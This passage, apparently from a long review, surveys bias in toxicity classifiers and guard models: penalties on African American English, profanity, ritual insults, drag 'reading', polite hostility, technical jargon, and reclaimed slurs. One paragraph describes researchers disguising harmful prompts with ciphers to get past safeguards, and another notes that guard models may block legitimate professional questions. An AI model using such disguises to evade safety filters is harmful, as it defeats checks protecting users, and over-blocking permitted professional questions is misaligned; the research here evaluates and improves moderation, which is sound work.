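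The tweets' wording was the same throughout, so some of the original "offensive" ratings depended on what annotators didn't know or hadn't considered. But the experiment can't show which ratings were right. The workers, three quarters of whom were white, may have understood the tweets better or may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Matching the keywords

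Perhaps the classifiers were reacting to a few words that are common in AAE and also common in abuse. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested this with five Twitter datasets, including the two above. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each and ran it on tweets by people whose language resembled that of Black or white neighbourhoods. Of 11 comparisons, nine showed a significantly higher rate of negative labels for the Black-aligned tweets. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word in its "-a" spelling, and again using only tweets that contained the b-word. Some of the results, with the Black-aligned rate first:

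| Training data and label | All tweets | With the n-word | With the b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: hate | 4.9% / 1.9% | 57.8% / 64.5% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% / 6.5% | 41.8% / 34.7% | 98.8% / 99.1% |
| Founta: hate | 11.1% / 6.1% | 91.2% / 93.0% | 7.4% / 2.7% |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% / 8.0% | 8.6% / 6.7% | 92.5% / 96.8% |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% / 4.8% | 14.7% / 10.0% | 96.3% / 94.4% |

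Most gaps persisted but shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson and Founta classifiers, the two with a "hate" label, applied it more often to white-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues had predicted that a sensible classifier would do this, since the word is more likely to be an attack when a white person uses it. But these classifiers were hardly sensible, because with the two labels combined, each flagged more than 99% of these tweets in either group.

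Black-aligned tweets contained the n-word 15 times as often as white-aligned tweets (2.25% against 0.15%) and the b-word about three times as often (1.7% against 0.5%). The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned ones. Tweets with either word can account for at most about 3.5 percentage points of this 13.8-point gap, because so few tweets contain them.

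The rest could come from other swear words, harmless features of AAE, or a real difference in how much abuse the two sets contained. Davidson and colleagues couldn't separate these causes without reliable labels for both harm and race.

### The annotators' beliefs

Some of the people who labelled these tweets may not have known the dialect. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the workers on the Founta dataset were in Venezuela. Feminist and anti-racist activists with expertise in discrimination labelled one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

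*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined whether annotators' attitudes are related to their ratings. In the study, 641 Americans answered questionnaires about their beliefs and rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, including five in AAE that contained neither swearing nor racism. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). No belief significantly predicted how offensive people found these posts, and Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them.

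In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 AAE posts that could contain swearing and reclaimed slurs. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did, and the link between conservatism and racism ratings was strongest for posts with the n-word.

Beliefs had a much larger effect on ratings of anti-Black posts. In the first study, racist beliefs correlated at −0.57 with rating those posts as racist. The same annotators could therefore both excuse attacks on Black people and rate harmless AAE as harmful, but their beliefs explain far more of the error on anti-Black posts. The result for race suggests that hiring more Black annotators would not be enough to correct labels on AAE. Telling annotators which dialect a post was written in had a clearer effect in the 2019 experiment, though neither study compared the ratings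 with what the writers meant.

### Separating grammar from swearing

Harris and colleagues asked which features of AAE triggered the classifiers. They trained two classifiers based on the language model BERT, one on the Davidson collection and one on the Founta collection, and applied them to 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be AAE. They then replaced each swear word or slur in about 6,000 of these tweets with a milder word of similar meaning and classified the tweets again.

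| | Original | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson classifier: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson classifier: hate | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta classifier: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta classifier: hate | 27.9% | 5.5% |

To study grammar, they listed phrases typical of four categories: auxiliary verbs ("we was"), aspect markers such as habitual "be", markers that come before a verb ("ain't", "stay"), and sentence-level patterns such as negative concord. The Davidson classifier called 28.5% of all the AAE tweets offensive. The rates for tweets matching each category were 28.3%, 27.9%, 28.7% and 25.4%, respectively.

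The swear words clearly mattered. Grammar made little difference, but the test was weak. Harris and colleagues compared AAE tweets with other AAE tweets, most of which presumably also had dialect features, so the test would not have detected a penalty on the dialect as a whole. They recommend that future work compare each construction with its standard English equivalent.

The phrase list was also crude. It included "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in casual English generally, and a search for "she be" will match "will she be there?", where the "be" is not habitual. Only 138 of the 50,000 tweets matched the sentence-level category. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that negative concord was among the strongest triggers of a preference for standard English when six language models continued a text in AAE. Continuing a text is a different task from judging harm,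 but the result shows that models can be sensitive to the grammar.

The swearing result has weaknesses too. After the replacements, the Davidson classifier still classified 64% of the tweets as offensive, more than twice the rate for the whole AAE sample. Some of these tweets may have been hostile in other ways, but nobody had labelled them for harm. Some replacements also failed, and in a check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. A few tweets received a harsher classification after the replacements. When "too many b-words got relationship or n-word problems" became "too many people got relationship or man problems", one classifier's output changed from offensive to hate.

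Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the swear-word experiment in 2023 and also found that the classifiers flagged the milder versions less often. But the results were "very sensitive" to the choice of replacement words, and the team couldn't recreate the original list because Harris and colleagues had not published their code. The drop from 96% to 64% is therefore specific to one word list. The reproduction did not cover the claim about grammar.

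Spelling can also raise a score. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, show that Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.24. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, gave them 0.03 and 0.76. The second version contains no swear word, but "fuhgit" looks a little like one, and a single pair can't show whether the classifiers reacted to that resemblance or to dialect spelling in general.

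In another of their pairs, "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" scored 0.24 on Perspective, and a version with the n-word, "neva" and "ina" scored 0.79. Both versions omit the copula "are", so its absence cannot explain the difference.

### When a swear word is part of the grammar

In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", with "his ass" acting as a pronoun. Harris and colleagues call this the "ass camouflage construction" and say speakers use it for drama and emphasis. The example comes from the linguist Arthur Spears, and Sap and colleagues used it to test Perspective in 2019. The sentence with "him" scored 6% and the AAE sentence scored 95%.

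That gap of 89 points can't be divided into a part for dialect and a part for swearing. Replacing "his ass" with "him" removes both. Replacing "ass" with "butt" removes the stronger word but also breaks the construction, since "I saw his butt yesterday" is about a part of the body. Harris and colleagues made this kind of replacement. In a tweet that began "ain't none wrong with yo ass", meaning that nothing was wrong with the person, changing "ass" to "butt" changed one classifier's label from hate to normal. So part of the effect they attribute to swearing may come from altering an AAE construction.

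Their grammar list has the reverse problem, because it includes entries such as "n-words be" and "b-words was", where a slur is the subject of a verb with AAE grammar. A tweet that matches one of these entries counts as an example of grammar but also contains a slur.

A classifier could avoid the problem by reading the whole phrase "his ass" as a pronoun and then judging what the sentence says about the person. "I saw his ass yesterday" means the speaker saw him, while "I'm gonna beat his ass" may be a threat because of the verb "beat". The construction itself therefore adds nothing under a policy against hate or threats. Its role is less clear under a toxicity policy that covers rudeness, because the phrase may sound rude in a job interview and ordinary among friends. This is a question about swearing as a style, which dialect alone doesn't settle.

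### Tests of newer models

The classifiers above are all several years old. Newer research mostly uses matched pairs, in which the same message appears in AAE and in standard English, but few of these studies measure judgements of harm, and even fewer include guard models.

Törnberg tested 19 general-purpose language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, as judges. Each model answered yes or no to whether a message was toxic, without seeing any dialect label. Each of the 20 messages had two versions that differed only in a fixed set of AAE features, including habitual "be", copula omission, negative concord and spellings such as "-in'". Eighteen models called the AAE versions toxic more often. The average difference was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 also judged the AAE versions angrier, by 15.3 points on average.

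None of the added features is a swear word, so swearing can't explain the difference. Harris and colleagues had recommended this comparison, and it suggests that form alone can influence a verdict. But all 20 messages expressed confrontation or frustration. A small influence may be enough to change the answer for such messages, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary ones. Törnberg doesn't report how many models had a toxicity gap that was statistically significant on its own. The models also had no written policy to apply, unlike many guard models.

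Dedicated safety filters don't all err in the same direction. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested three filters that screen text prompts for image generators, using 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in AAE and four other dialects.

| | Harmless prompts flagged: standard / AAE | Harmful prompts flagged: standard / AAE |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% / 32.4% | 71.6% / 88.1% |
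| LatentGuard | 3.8% / 8.1% | 37.3% / 52.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.2% / 0.1% | 30.0% / 26.9% |

NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, flagged prompts in AAE more often, whether or not they were harmful. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed slightly more of the harmful ones in AAE.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to each standard prompt until a language model's numerical representation of it was as far from the original as the dialect version's was. The typos hardly changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result.

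Vocabulary might also raise a prompt's harm score. One prompt described a boy on a skateboard doing a "dynamic jump trick", and the AAE version called it a "sick jump trick and stuff". The NSFW-T score was 0.05 for the original and 0.92 for the AAE version, and the word "sick" may have contributed as much to the increase as any dialect grammar. No native speaker had checked the rewritten prompts.

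An earlier study seems more reassuring. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three small language models to rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties, including rule-based versions of ten English dialects. Their measure of dialectal consistency is

consistency = 1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on a dialect|.

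The models scored 96% to 98% on consistency for English. But this measure compares overall accuracy, so opposite errors can cancel out. For example, across Kim and colleagues' harmless and harmful prompts together, NSFW-T was 78.3% accurate on standard English and 77.5% accurate on AAE. That gives a consistency of about 99%, even though the filter's false positive rate doubled on AAE. Faisal and colleagues' models also agreed with human ratings only about half the time, so they could get many different statements wrong in each dialect without changing their overall accuracy.

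There is very little evidence on guard models. There appears to be no published test of Llama Guard or WildGuard on matched dialect pairs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested two current multilingual guard models, but it compared eleven languages, not dialects of the same language. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that the older classifier toxic-bert scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. The texts were not matched, so some of that difference may come from their content.

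Other recent studies use paired texts to measure dialect bias in tasks other than harm classification. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on AAE texts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found that models associate AAE tweets with stereotyped traits, and more strongly when given both versions of a tweet together. These results make a dialect penalty in guard models more plausible, but they can't show whether a given guard model has one or how large it is.

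Researchers disagree about the cause. Sabadin and colleagues argue that a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, since AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data. But *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that AAE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Kim and colleagues reproduced a penalty by training a filter only on standard English and removed it by adding balanced dialect data, but in their data both versions of each prompt had the same label. The Davidson collection contained too much AAE, if anything, yet the classifier trained on it had the largest gaps of the five. More AAE text helps when its labels are right and harmless examples are common enough for a model to learn from.

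Better tests also need better pairs of AAE and standard English texts. Earlier research reviewed in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models attempting AAE often make grammatical mistakes and reinforce stereotypes. A filter that flags such a text may be reacting to these flaws rather than to the dialect itself. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) instead uses recorded interviews with AAE speakers from several regions and generations to test whether models can identify the dialect's grammar. Interviews like these could supply natural AAE for testing guard models, but someone who knows both varieties would still have to write the standard English versions and check that each is as friendly or hostile as the original.

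## Register: profanity, politeness and ritual insult

People choose their register more freely than their dialect. A speaker of AAE uses habitual "be" because that is how the dialect expresses a habit, but someone who writes "I would be grateful for a reply" to a landlord and "answer your damn phone" to a friend has picked a style for each reader. That choice can reveal what the writer thinks of the reader, so register is a more defensible feature for a classifier than dialect. But people also swear in excitement and insult friends for fun, and some demean whole groups in formal prose.

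Register and dialect can also be hard to tell apart. "Cant fuhgit you", the respelling that raised toxicity scores in tests by Resende and colleagues, could be dialect, casual spelling or both.

### Swearing without hostility

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings and categorized the comments where the two differed. Of the comments that Perspective scored high and people rated low, 82% were categorized as profanity, such as "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Another 4% used negative words fondly, as in "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing".

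The participants rarely found profanity toxic, which makes a swear word weak evidence even of rudeness.

The 82% is a share of Perspective's errors, so it doesn't show how often a harmless comment with a swear word gets a high score. Sabadin and colleagues point out that four models handled harmless profanity almost perfectly in HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, but those models had to detect hate, a narrower category than toxicity. In the experiment by Harris and colleagues, however, replacing swear words in AAE tweets with milder ones lowered the rates of both "offensive" and "hate" labels.

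### Ritual insults

In many Black communities in the United States, people play a game of trading insults, often about each other's mothers. Its names include "the dozens", "sounding" and "snapping". *Black Ritual Insulting in the Americas* (Schwegler, 2007) gives a typical example: "If ugliness were bricks, your mother would be a housing project." Schwegler also recorded ritual insults in Black communities in Colombia and Ecuador.

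The players don't mean these lines as statements of fact. A good snap is original, quick, made for one particular opponent, and so exaggerated that everyone knows it is false. The players perform for an audience and don't touch each other. Perhaps the most basic convention is that they already know each other, so a player who knows the opponent's family can presumably avoid a taunt that happens to be true.

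*Rules for ritual insults* (Labov, 1972) sets out the rules for a game of trading ritual insults, which excludes personal ones. According to Schwegler's summary of Labov's work, the target of a ritual insult answers with another ritual insult, while the target of a personal insult denies it, makes an excuse or plays it down. In one exchange Labov recorded, a player said the other's mother was so old she had spider webs under her arms, and the other player answered with a cruder line about the first player's mother. If he had said "she's only 38", he would have been treating the insult as a claim about his mother's age.

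Kochman (1983), in *The boundary between play and nonplay in black verbal dueling*, argued that Labov had drawn the line in the wrong place. On this view, personal insults are also part of the game, and people make accusations and denials both in play and in serious disputes. A denial would then be poor evidence that the play had stopped. Schwegler also cites Geneva Smitherman's 1995 observation that speakers were merging the two kinds of insult under the name "snaps". The game can also turn serious. A player who loses their temper loses the contest, and sometimes a fight follows.

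Even if Kochman is right, replies are useful evidence. *You're too thick to change the station* (Bączkowska, 2021) classifies replies to insults on Twitter and assumes that whether an utterance is an insult depends mainly on whether its target finds it offensive. The target can show this in words or behaviour, and Bączkowska also counts silence as a reply. But a classifier that screens posts before publication has no replies to use, and silence is ambiguous because the target may be hurt, bored or offline.

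The form of a ritual insult isn't enough to clear a post either. A bully can post jokes about a stranger's mother under the stranger's photos when the stranger never agreed to play. Two people who know each other and trade exaggerated insults are much more likely to be playing, but a classifier needs the conversation to detect that.

### Mock impoliteness among drag performers

Drag performers have a similar practice called reading. *Reading Is What?* (Passa, 2023) quotes a definition of it as "witty and creative language that serves to cut or put someone down". In *The use of 'reading' as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness*, McKinnon studied the backstage talk of four drag queens. Outsiders could have taken their remarks for real rudeness, but the performers valued them, partly as a way of "building a thick skin" against hostility from LGBT and non-LGBT people.

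Linguists call this mock impoliteness. Jonathan Culpeper defined it in 2011 as the use of impolite forms whose effects the context mostly or entirely cancels. Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, add that in queer communities it often includes slurs that outsiders use in harassment.

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through Perspective and compared the toxicity levels of whole accounts with those of white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic. When the researchers read the tweets, they found words that are conventionally offensive but had other meanings in LGBTQ speech. One tweet, by Darienne Lake, congratulated a performer on appearing on *American Idol* and began "So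 proud of this b-word".

We can't tell from the comparison between accounts how many of these tweets a site would have removed, because that depends on each tweet's score and the site's threshold. The drag queens may well have sworn more than the white nationalists, so Perspective may have been right about which accounts contained more rude words. But the b-word in Lake's tweet was affectionate, so the score was a poor measure even of rudeness. Some of the white nationalists' racist tweets also received low scores, so a site that used the score to find hate would flag some affectionate tweets and miss some racist ones.

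Díaz and colleagues argue that mutual consent is not enough reason for a site to allow rough language, because two homophobes can happily exchange anti-gay slurs. Consent can also be missing within the drag community, where a newcomer may mistake a read for malice. On Twitter, a joke meant for other drag queens also reaches strangers who don't know the convention.

They propose looking at what the language achieves, and they call "the verifiable absence of harm" a sufficient condition for allowing it. This standard is demanding if a site applies it before publishing a post, because the site will rarely have proof that a post of any kind will hurt nobody.

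Moderation may also change how people write. Goizueta Business School's *Is AI Censoring Us?* describes research by Ramnath Chellappa and Jonathan Gomez Martinez on Twitter's shift towards AI moderation in 2020. They analysed 3.8 million tweets and replies from 2,751 users, 1,224 of whom identified as LGBTQ+ in their profiles. These users' reclaimed language, which includes the insults used in reading, fell by 27% while AI moderation was in effect. The researchers attribute the drop to the moderation. But it is hard to interpret, because Twitter made the change in response to the pandemic, which also altered what people were talking about, and the article doesn't give the corresponding figure for the other 1,527 users.

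### Hostility in polite language

The sentence "Women are too kind for politics, and we should spare them the burden of voting" contains no swear words and includes a compliment, but it means that women should lose a basic right. Researchers call such hostility implicit because the reader has to infer the attack from the sentence's claims or assumptions.

*Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) compared Perspective's scores for tweets with explicit misogyny, implicit misogyny and neither. The explicitly misogynistic tweets resembled the comments that Perspective was trained to score as toxic. The scores of the implicitly misogynistic tweets were spread almost evenly across the scale, with more very low scores than very high ones, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably have caught less than a fifth of them.

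Perspective's errors in the 2021 comparison with human ratings fit this pattern. Of the comments that it scored low but people rated as toxic, 39% were attacks on identity, 17% were political attacks and 9% were threats. One identity attack was worded as a proposal for fighting racism, and one threat described a way of killing people in the tone of a practical tip.

These results are old, and current language models are much better at working out what a sentence implies, but the problem remains. Sabadin and colleagues cite SEAHateCheck, a 2026 set of hate speech tests for Southeast Asian languages, which found persistent weaknesses on implicit hate. They also cite RTP-LX, a 2025 study across 28 languages in which language models acting as judges had difficulty with microaggressions and other subtle content.

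Keyword searches for training data turn up few polite attacks, which may contribute to classifiers missing them. A model trained on the search results may even learn that courteous language is a sign of safety.

That would be especially dangerous in private messages. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a 2016 analysis of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children. It found that the offenders built trust through praise, small talk and questions about relationships. They also tried to isolate the supposed child and keep the contact secret. Most of these messages would look friendly on their own.

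### Technical language

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender or investor assigns to an asset, to allow for risk. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompt "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". This is a request for help in hiding risk, but a classifier trained only on the everyday meaning of "haircut" will treat it as harmless.

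To test guard models on such language, the team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia pages on finance, medicine and law. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around these terms, and the team derived harmless ones from Wikipedia articles. Three other language models sorted the prompts and the responses to them into 13 categories of harm and one for harmless text. The team kept an item only if at least two of the models chose the same category, which left a test set of 2,275 items. The team also trained its own guard model, ExpGuard, on separate data that included about 20,000 specialist items made in the same way.

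The F1 scores for classifying prompts were:

| Classifier | Finance | Medicine | Law | All three fields | Average of six general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| WildGuard | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ExpGuard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

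A score near zero means Perspective caught almost none of the harmful prompts. ShieldGemma's 0.17 means it caught about a tenth of them, unless most of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Many of these misses probably have little to do with jargon. Perspective measures rudeness, and a request for help with fraud can be polite. ShieldGemma's policies on hate, harassment and dangerous content don't obviously cover misleading asset valuations.

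WildGuard's results are a better test of whether jargon makes harm harder to detect, because its training covers many more kinds of risk. It scored 0.84 on both the specialist prompts and the general benchmarks, while Llama Guard 3 dropped from 0.79 on the general benchmarks to 0.71 on the specialist prompts. The two sets of prompts may differ in difficulty, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that technical vocabulary is a moderate problem for some guard models and a small one for others.

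When the team retrained ExpGuard without the specialist training examples, its score on the specialist prompts fell from 0.93 to 0.85, about the same as WildGuard's. But those examples came from the same process as the test set, and that process produced harmful and harmless prompts in different ways. ExpGuard may therefore have learned some differences in how GPT-4o phrased the two kinds, as well as what the terms mean.

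The labels have limits too. Several of the researchers, who have worked in banking, checked the finance items. They agreed closely with the models' labels for prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they were correcting existing labels, which may have made them more likely to agree. No doctors or lawyers checked the other two fields. Some of the labels are also debatable. The dataset labels as harmful a prompt asking how to do arbitrage betting, which means betting with several bookmakers so that every outcome pays, although its own explanation includes the caveat that the practice isn't always illegal.

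For doctors, lawyers and bankers, the more common problem may be false positives. A pharmacist who asks about lethal doses needs an answer, and so does a compliance officer who asks how traders hide losses. Choi and colleagues designed their data to expose harm that guard models miss, and their F1 scores don't show how often the models block legitimate professional questions.

Choi and colleagues applied jailbreaks to the harmful specialist prompts, rewriting them to get past safeguards, for example by putting them into a cipher. But Llama Guard 3 and some other guard models flagged more of the rewritten prompts than of the originals. The researchers suspect that these models had missed the harm in the originals and flagged the rewritten versions because of the disguise.

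### When register counts as evidence

A disguise can be legitimate evidence, because people with harmless questions rarely put them into a cipher. What matters is how much more often a style appears in hostile messages than in harmless ones. If r is the style, then

odds of hostility given r = odds of hostility before seeing r × Pr(r | hostile) / Pr(r | harmless).

A sudden change of register can be informative even when the same words from someone else are not. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of Ana's messages and 2% of Ben's are hostile. Ana swears in 60% of her hostile messages and 40% of her harmless ones, so a swear word from her multiplies the odds of hostility by 1.5 and raises the probability from 2% to 3%. Ben swears in 30% of his hostile messages and 1% of his harmless ones, so a swear word from him multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to 38%.

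A classifier that scores each post on its own can't make this distinction. If it is trained on equal numbers of messages by Ana and Ben, it will treat swearing as multiplying the odds of hostility by about 2.2 for both. It will then give each message with a swear word a 4.3% chance of being hostile, which is too high for Ana and far too low for Ben. If Ana's habits are common in her community, scores will be too high across that community. Using each writer's usual style would fix this, but the operator would have to store and analyse people's past messages. None of the studies above tested a classifier that uses this information.

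Some fixed phrases are informative without any history. People conventionally use "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop" to make a threat while sounding concerned, so a classifier may treat this wording as evidence under a policy against threats. It still needs to check the context, since a neighbour might write the same sentence before a flood.

Register is also easy to change deliberately. A writer who learns that swearing triggers removal can make the same threat politely, and someone who wants dangerous instructions can adopt the tone of a nurse or a lawyer. A polite or professional tone is therefore weak evidence by itself that a text is harmless. People who use mock impoliteness can also avoid removal by writing politely, but they lose the style that makes the joke work.

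If a forum for job seekers bans swearing, a swear word is direct evidence of a violation, regardless of who wrote it or how kindly they meant it. But a member who swears at a slow website breaks the rule without attacking anyone.

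## Slurs and their reclaimed use

Slurs are stronger evidence of hate speech than swear words are, because a slur refers to a group of people and usually expresses contempt for them, while a swear word can express anger at anything, such as a slow website. But a gay man who texts his friends "dinner at eight, f-words" uses the same word an attacker would. Philosophers of language disagree about how one word can both degrade and affirm, and the information a classifier would need to tell the two uses apart depends on which explanation is right.

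### A second meaning

One explanation is that a reclaimed slur has acquired a second meaning. In the philosopher Robin Jeshion's 2020 account, which *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) compares with a rival, some members of the targeted group start using the word in a new way and others imitate them. Eventually a new convention replaces the old one or exists beside it. If both conventions exist, the word has a hostile meaning and a friendly one, much as "mouse" can mean an animal or a computer device.

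Jeshion distinguishes two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people use the word openly to express pride in their group and present it as a suitable name for that group. "Queer" is the standard example, and outsiders may now use it too. In insular reclamation, members use the word with one another to express solidarity against oppression but don't invite outsiders to use it. Jeshion's examples include the n-word and the b-word.

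On this account, a classifier has to identify which meaning the writer intends, as it would with any ambiguous word. The surrounding words will often be enough for "queer", but for the n-word the classifier also needs information about who is speaking, because only insiders can use the friendly meaning. Spelling helps somewhat because the friendly use usually ends in "-a", though outsiders can type that spelling too.

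The main objection to treating the friendly use of a slur as a second meaning is that this doesn't explain why only insiders can use it. Anyone can use "mouse" for the animal or the computer device, so if the n-word has a friendly meaning, it is unclear why outsiders can't use it too. Pavone discusses this as the "Appropriation Worry". Jeshion answers that an insular slur expresses solidarity in a shared experience of discrimination, which outsiders don't have. Jusińska argues that Jeshion says too little about how the new meaning arises. The activists who handed out "Queers Read This" leaflets at New York's 1990 Pride parade wanted people to hear the insult in "queer", so that they could turn it against homophobia.

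### An echo of the insult

Claudia Bianchi argued in 2014 that a reclaimed slur keeps its hostile meaning and that friendly speakers echo it. To echo a thought is to attribute it to someone else while showing one's own attitude to it, as when a person caught in a storm repeats the forecast of "a lovely sunny day". In Bianchi's example, Al, a gay man, tells a gay friend that their new colleague Tom is surely an f-word. Al asserts that Tom is gay and also mocks the idea that gay men deserve contempt.

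The speaker's identity matters on this account because it is evidence of their attitude. Bob can take Al's irony for granted. A straight friend might reject homophobia just as firmly, but someone who overheard that friend couldn't be sure of that. Bianchi allows that selected outsiders can use the word where the context makes their attitude clear. *Call me by my name* (Bianchi, 2024) adds that insiders' friendly uses can help build a positive identity for the group and set its boundaries.

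A classifier would therefore need to detect irony, which includes working out whose opinion the writer is repeating and whether the writer rejects it. Listeners can use tone of voice and facial expression, but a classifier has only emojis, exaggeration and perhaps the earlier messages. Knowing that the writer is gay would help but would not be enough, since a gay man can also use the f-slur to demean another gay man.

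Jeshion objects that irony leaves the hostile meaning intact, so the account can't explain how a slur becomes harmless. A university that advertises a course in queer history isn't mocking anyone. To solve this, Jusińska combines the two accounts. Insiders first echo the insult, then begin to identify with the word, and others imitate them. If the new use reaches the wider public, outsiders may adopt it, recognise it without adopting it, or change it. "Queer" began as a confrontational term and became an umbrella term that many straight people find unthreatening.

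Reclamation can also fail. Jusińska cites Cassie Herbert's argument that when hearers mistake a reclaimed use for an ordinary slur, the use reinforces the contempt that the speaker wanted to undermine.

### A rule about who may say it

Both accounts assume that a slur offends because of what it expresses about its target. Anderson and Lepore (2013), in *What Did You Call Me?*, reject that assumption. They argue that slurs are prohibited words, and that using one offends because it breaks the prohibition. Insiders can use the word because the prohibition has an exception for them.

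A classifier would then have to establish whether the text contains the word and whether the writer falls under the exception. A list of words is enough to detect the slur, but it is often unclear from the text whether the writer is exempt, which is why some developers build systems that infer who the author is. The writer's tone would matter much less than it does for Bianchi. Even a quotation could cause offence, and Stojnić and Lepore (2026) observe in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* that slurs still offend when people merely quote or display them.

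In *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022), Lepore has since attributed the offence to negative associations triggered by particular pronunciations and spellings, rather than to the word itself. This could explain why writing "the n-word" offends less than writing out the word it stands for. Antony, in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that a spelling offends because readers recognise which word it spells.

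The main objection to the prohibition account is that people had some reason to prohibit these words and not others. *The semantics and pragmatics of racial and ethnic slurs* (Sileo, 2018) accepts much of Anderson and Lepore's case but insists there is more to slurs than the prohibition. *The Pragmatics of Slurs* (Bolinger, 2015) proposes that the offence comes from the speaker's choice of word. Someone who could have said "gay men" but says the f-word instead signals that they endorse the slur and its associations. If Bolinger is right, a classifier should take into account why the writer chose the slur over the neutral word.

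In 2018, Anderson applied to slurs the idea of communities of practice, which are groups of people who do something together and develop shared ways of talking. Membership depends on taking part as well as on who someone is. Black Americans have many such communities, which can have different rules about the n-word, and many Black people think nobody should use it. This account fits the facts better than a single rule does, but it is hard to apply, because a classifier couldn't determine which community's rules governed a post just from the fact that its writer was Black.

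### Judging the same text with different authors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much people's judgements of a tweet depend on who they think wrote it. They selected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles that used a slur without apparent contempt but that the classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled each blank with eight different words in turn, including "queer" and the f-word, to create the dataset QueerReclaimLex.

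Six transgender or non-binary annotators rated the texts, two per text. They judged each text once as if the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to and once as if the writer did not. They labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful under the first assumption and 82.4% under the second.

The annotators' instructions account for part of this gap. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including pejorative use of a slur, applied only to outsiders. An insider's post could count as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. Without these instructions, the annotators might have distinguished less sharply between insiders and outsiders. Even under these criteria, they marked some insiders' posts as harmful, more often when the writer applied the slur to other people.

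The researchers then tested Perspective, Detoxify and three older language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral). On texts whose author was assumed to be an insider, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful ones, but 82% of the texts it flagged were harmless. Its F1 was about 0.30, compared with about 0.27 for flagging every text. Telling the model that the writer was an insider raised its F1 to 0.39, and adding four worked examples raised it to 0.47.

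In some texts the wording shows that the writer belongs to the group, as in "some of us are actually really dumb". On 464 texts of this kind, no model's F1 exceeded 0.24. The published figures imply that only about 15 of these texts were harmful. When harm is that rare, even a fairly low false positive rate produces a low F1, so error rates are more informative. The same figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless texts when it had no information about the author. Mistral achieved the best F1 when it was given the author's identity and the worked examples. It flagged only about 5% of the harmless texts, but it missed 10 of the 15 harmful ones.

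The choice of slur to fill the blank also influenced the models much more than the annotators. It explained at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when the models had no information about the author, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings.

### Disagreement among insiders

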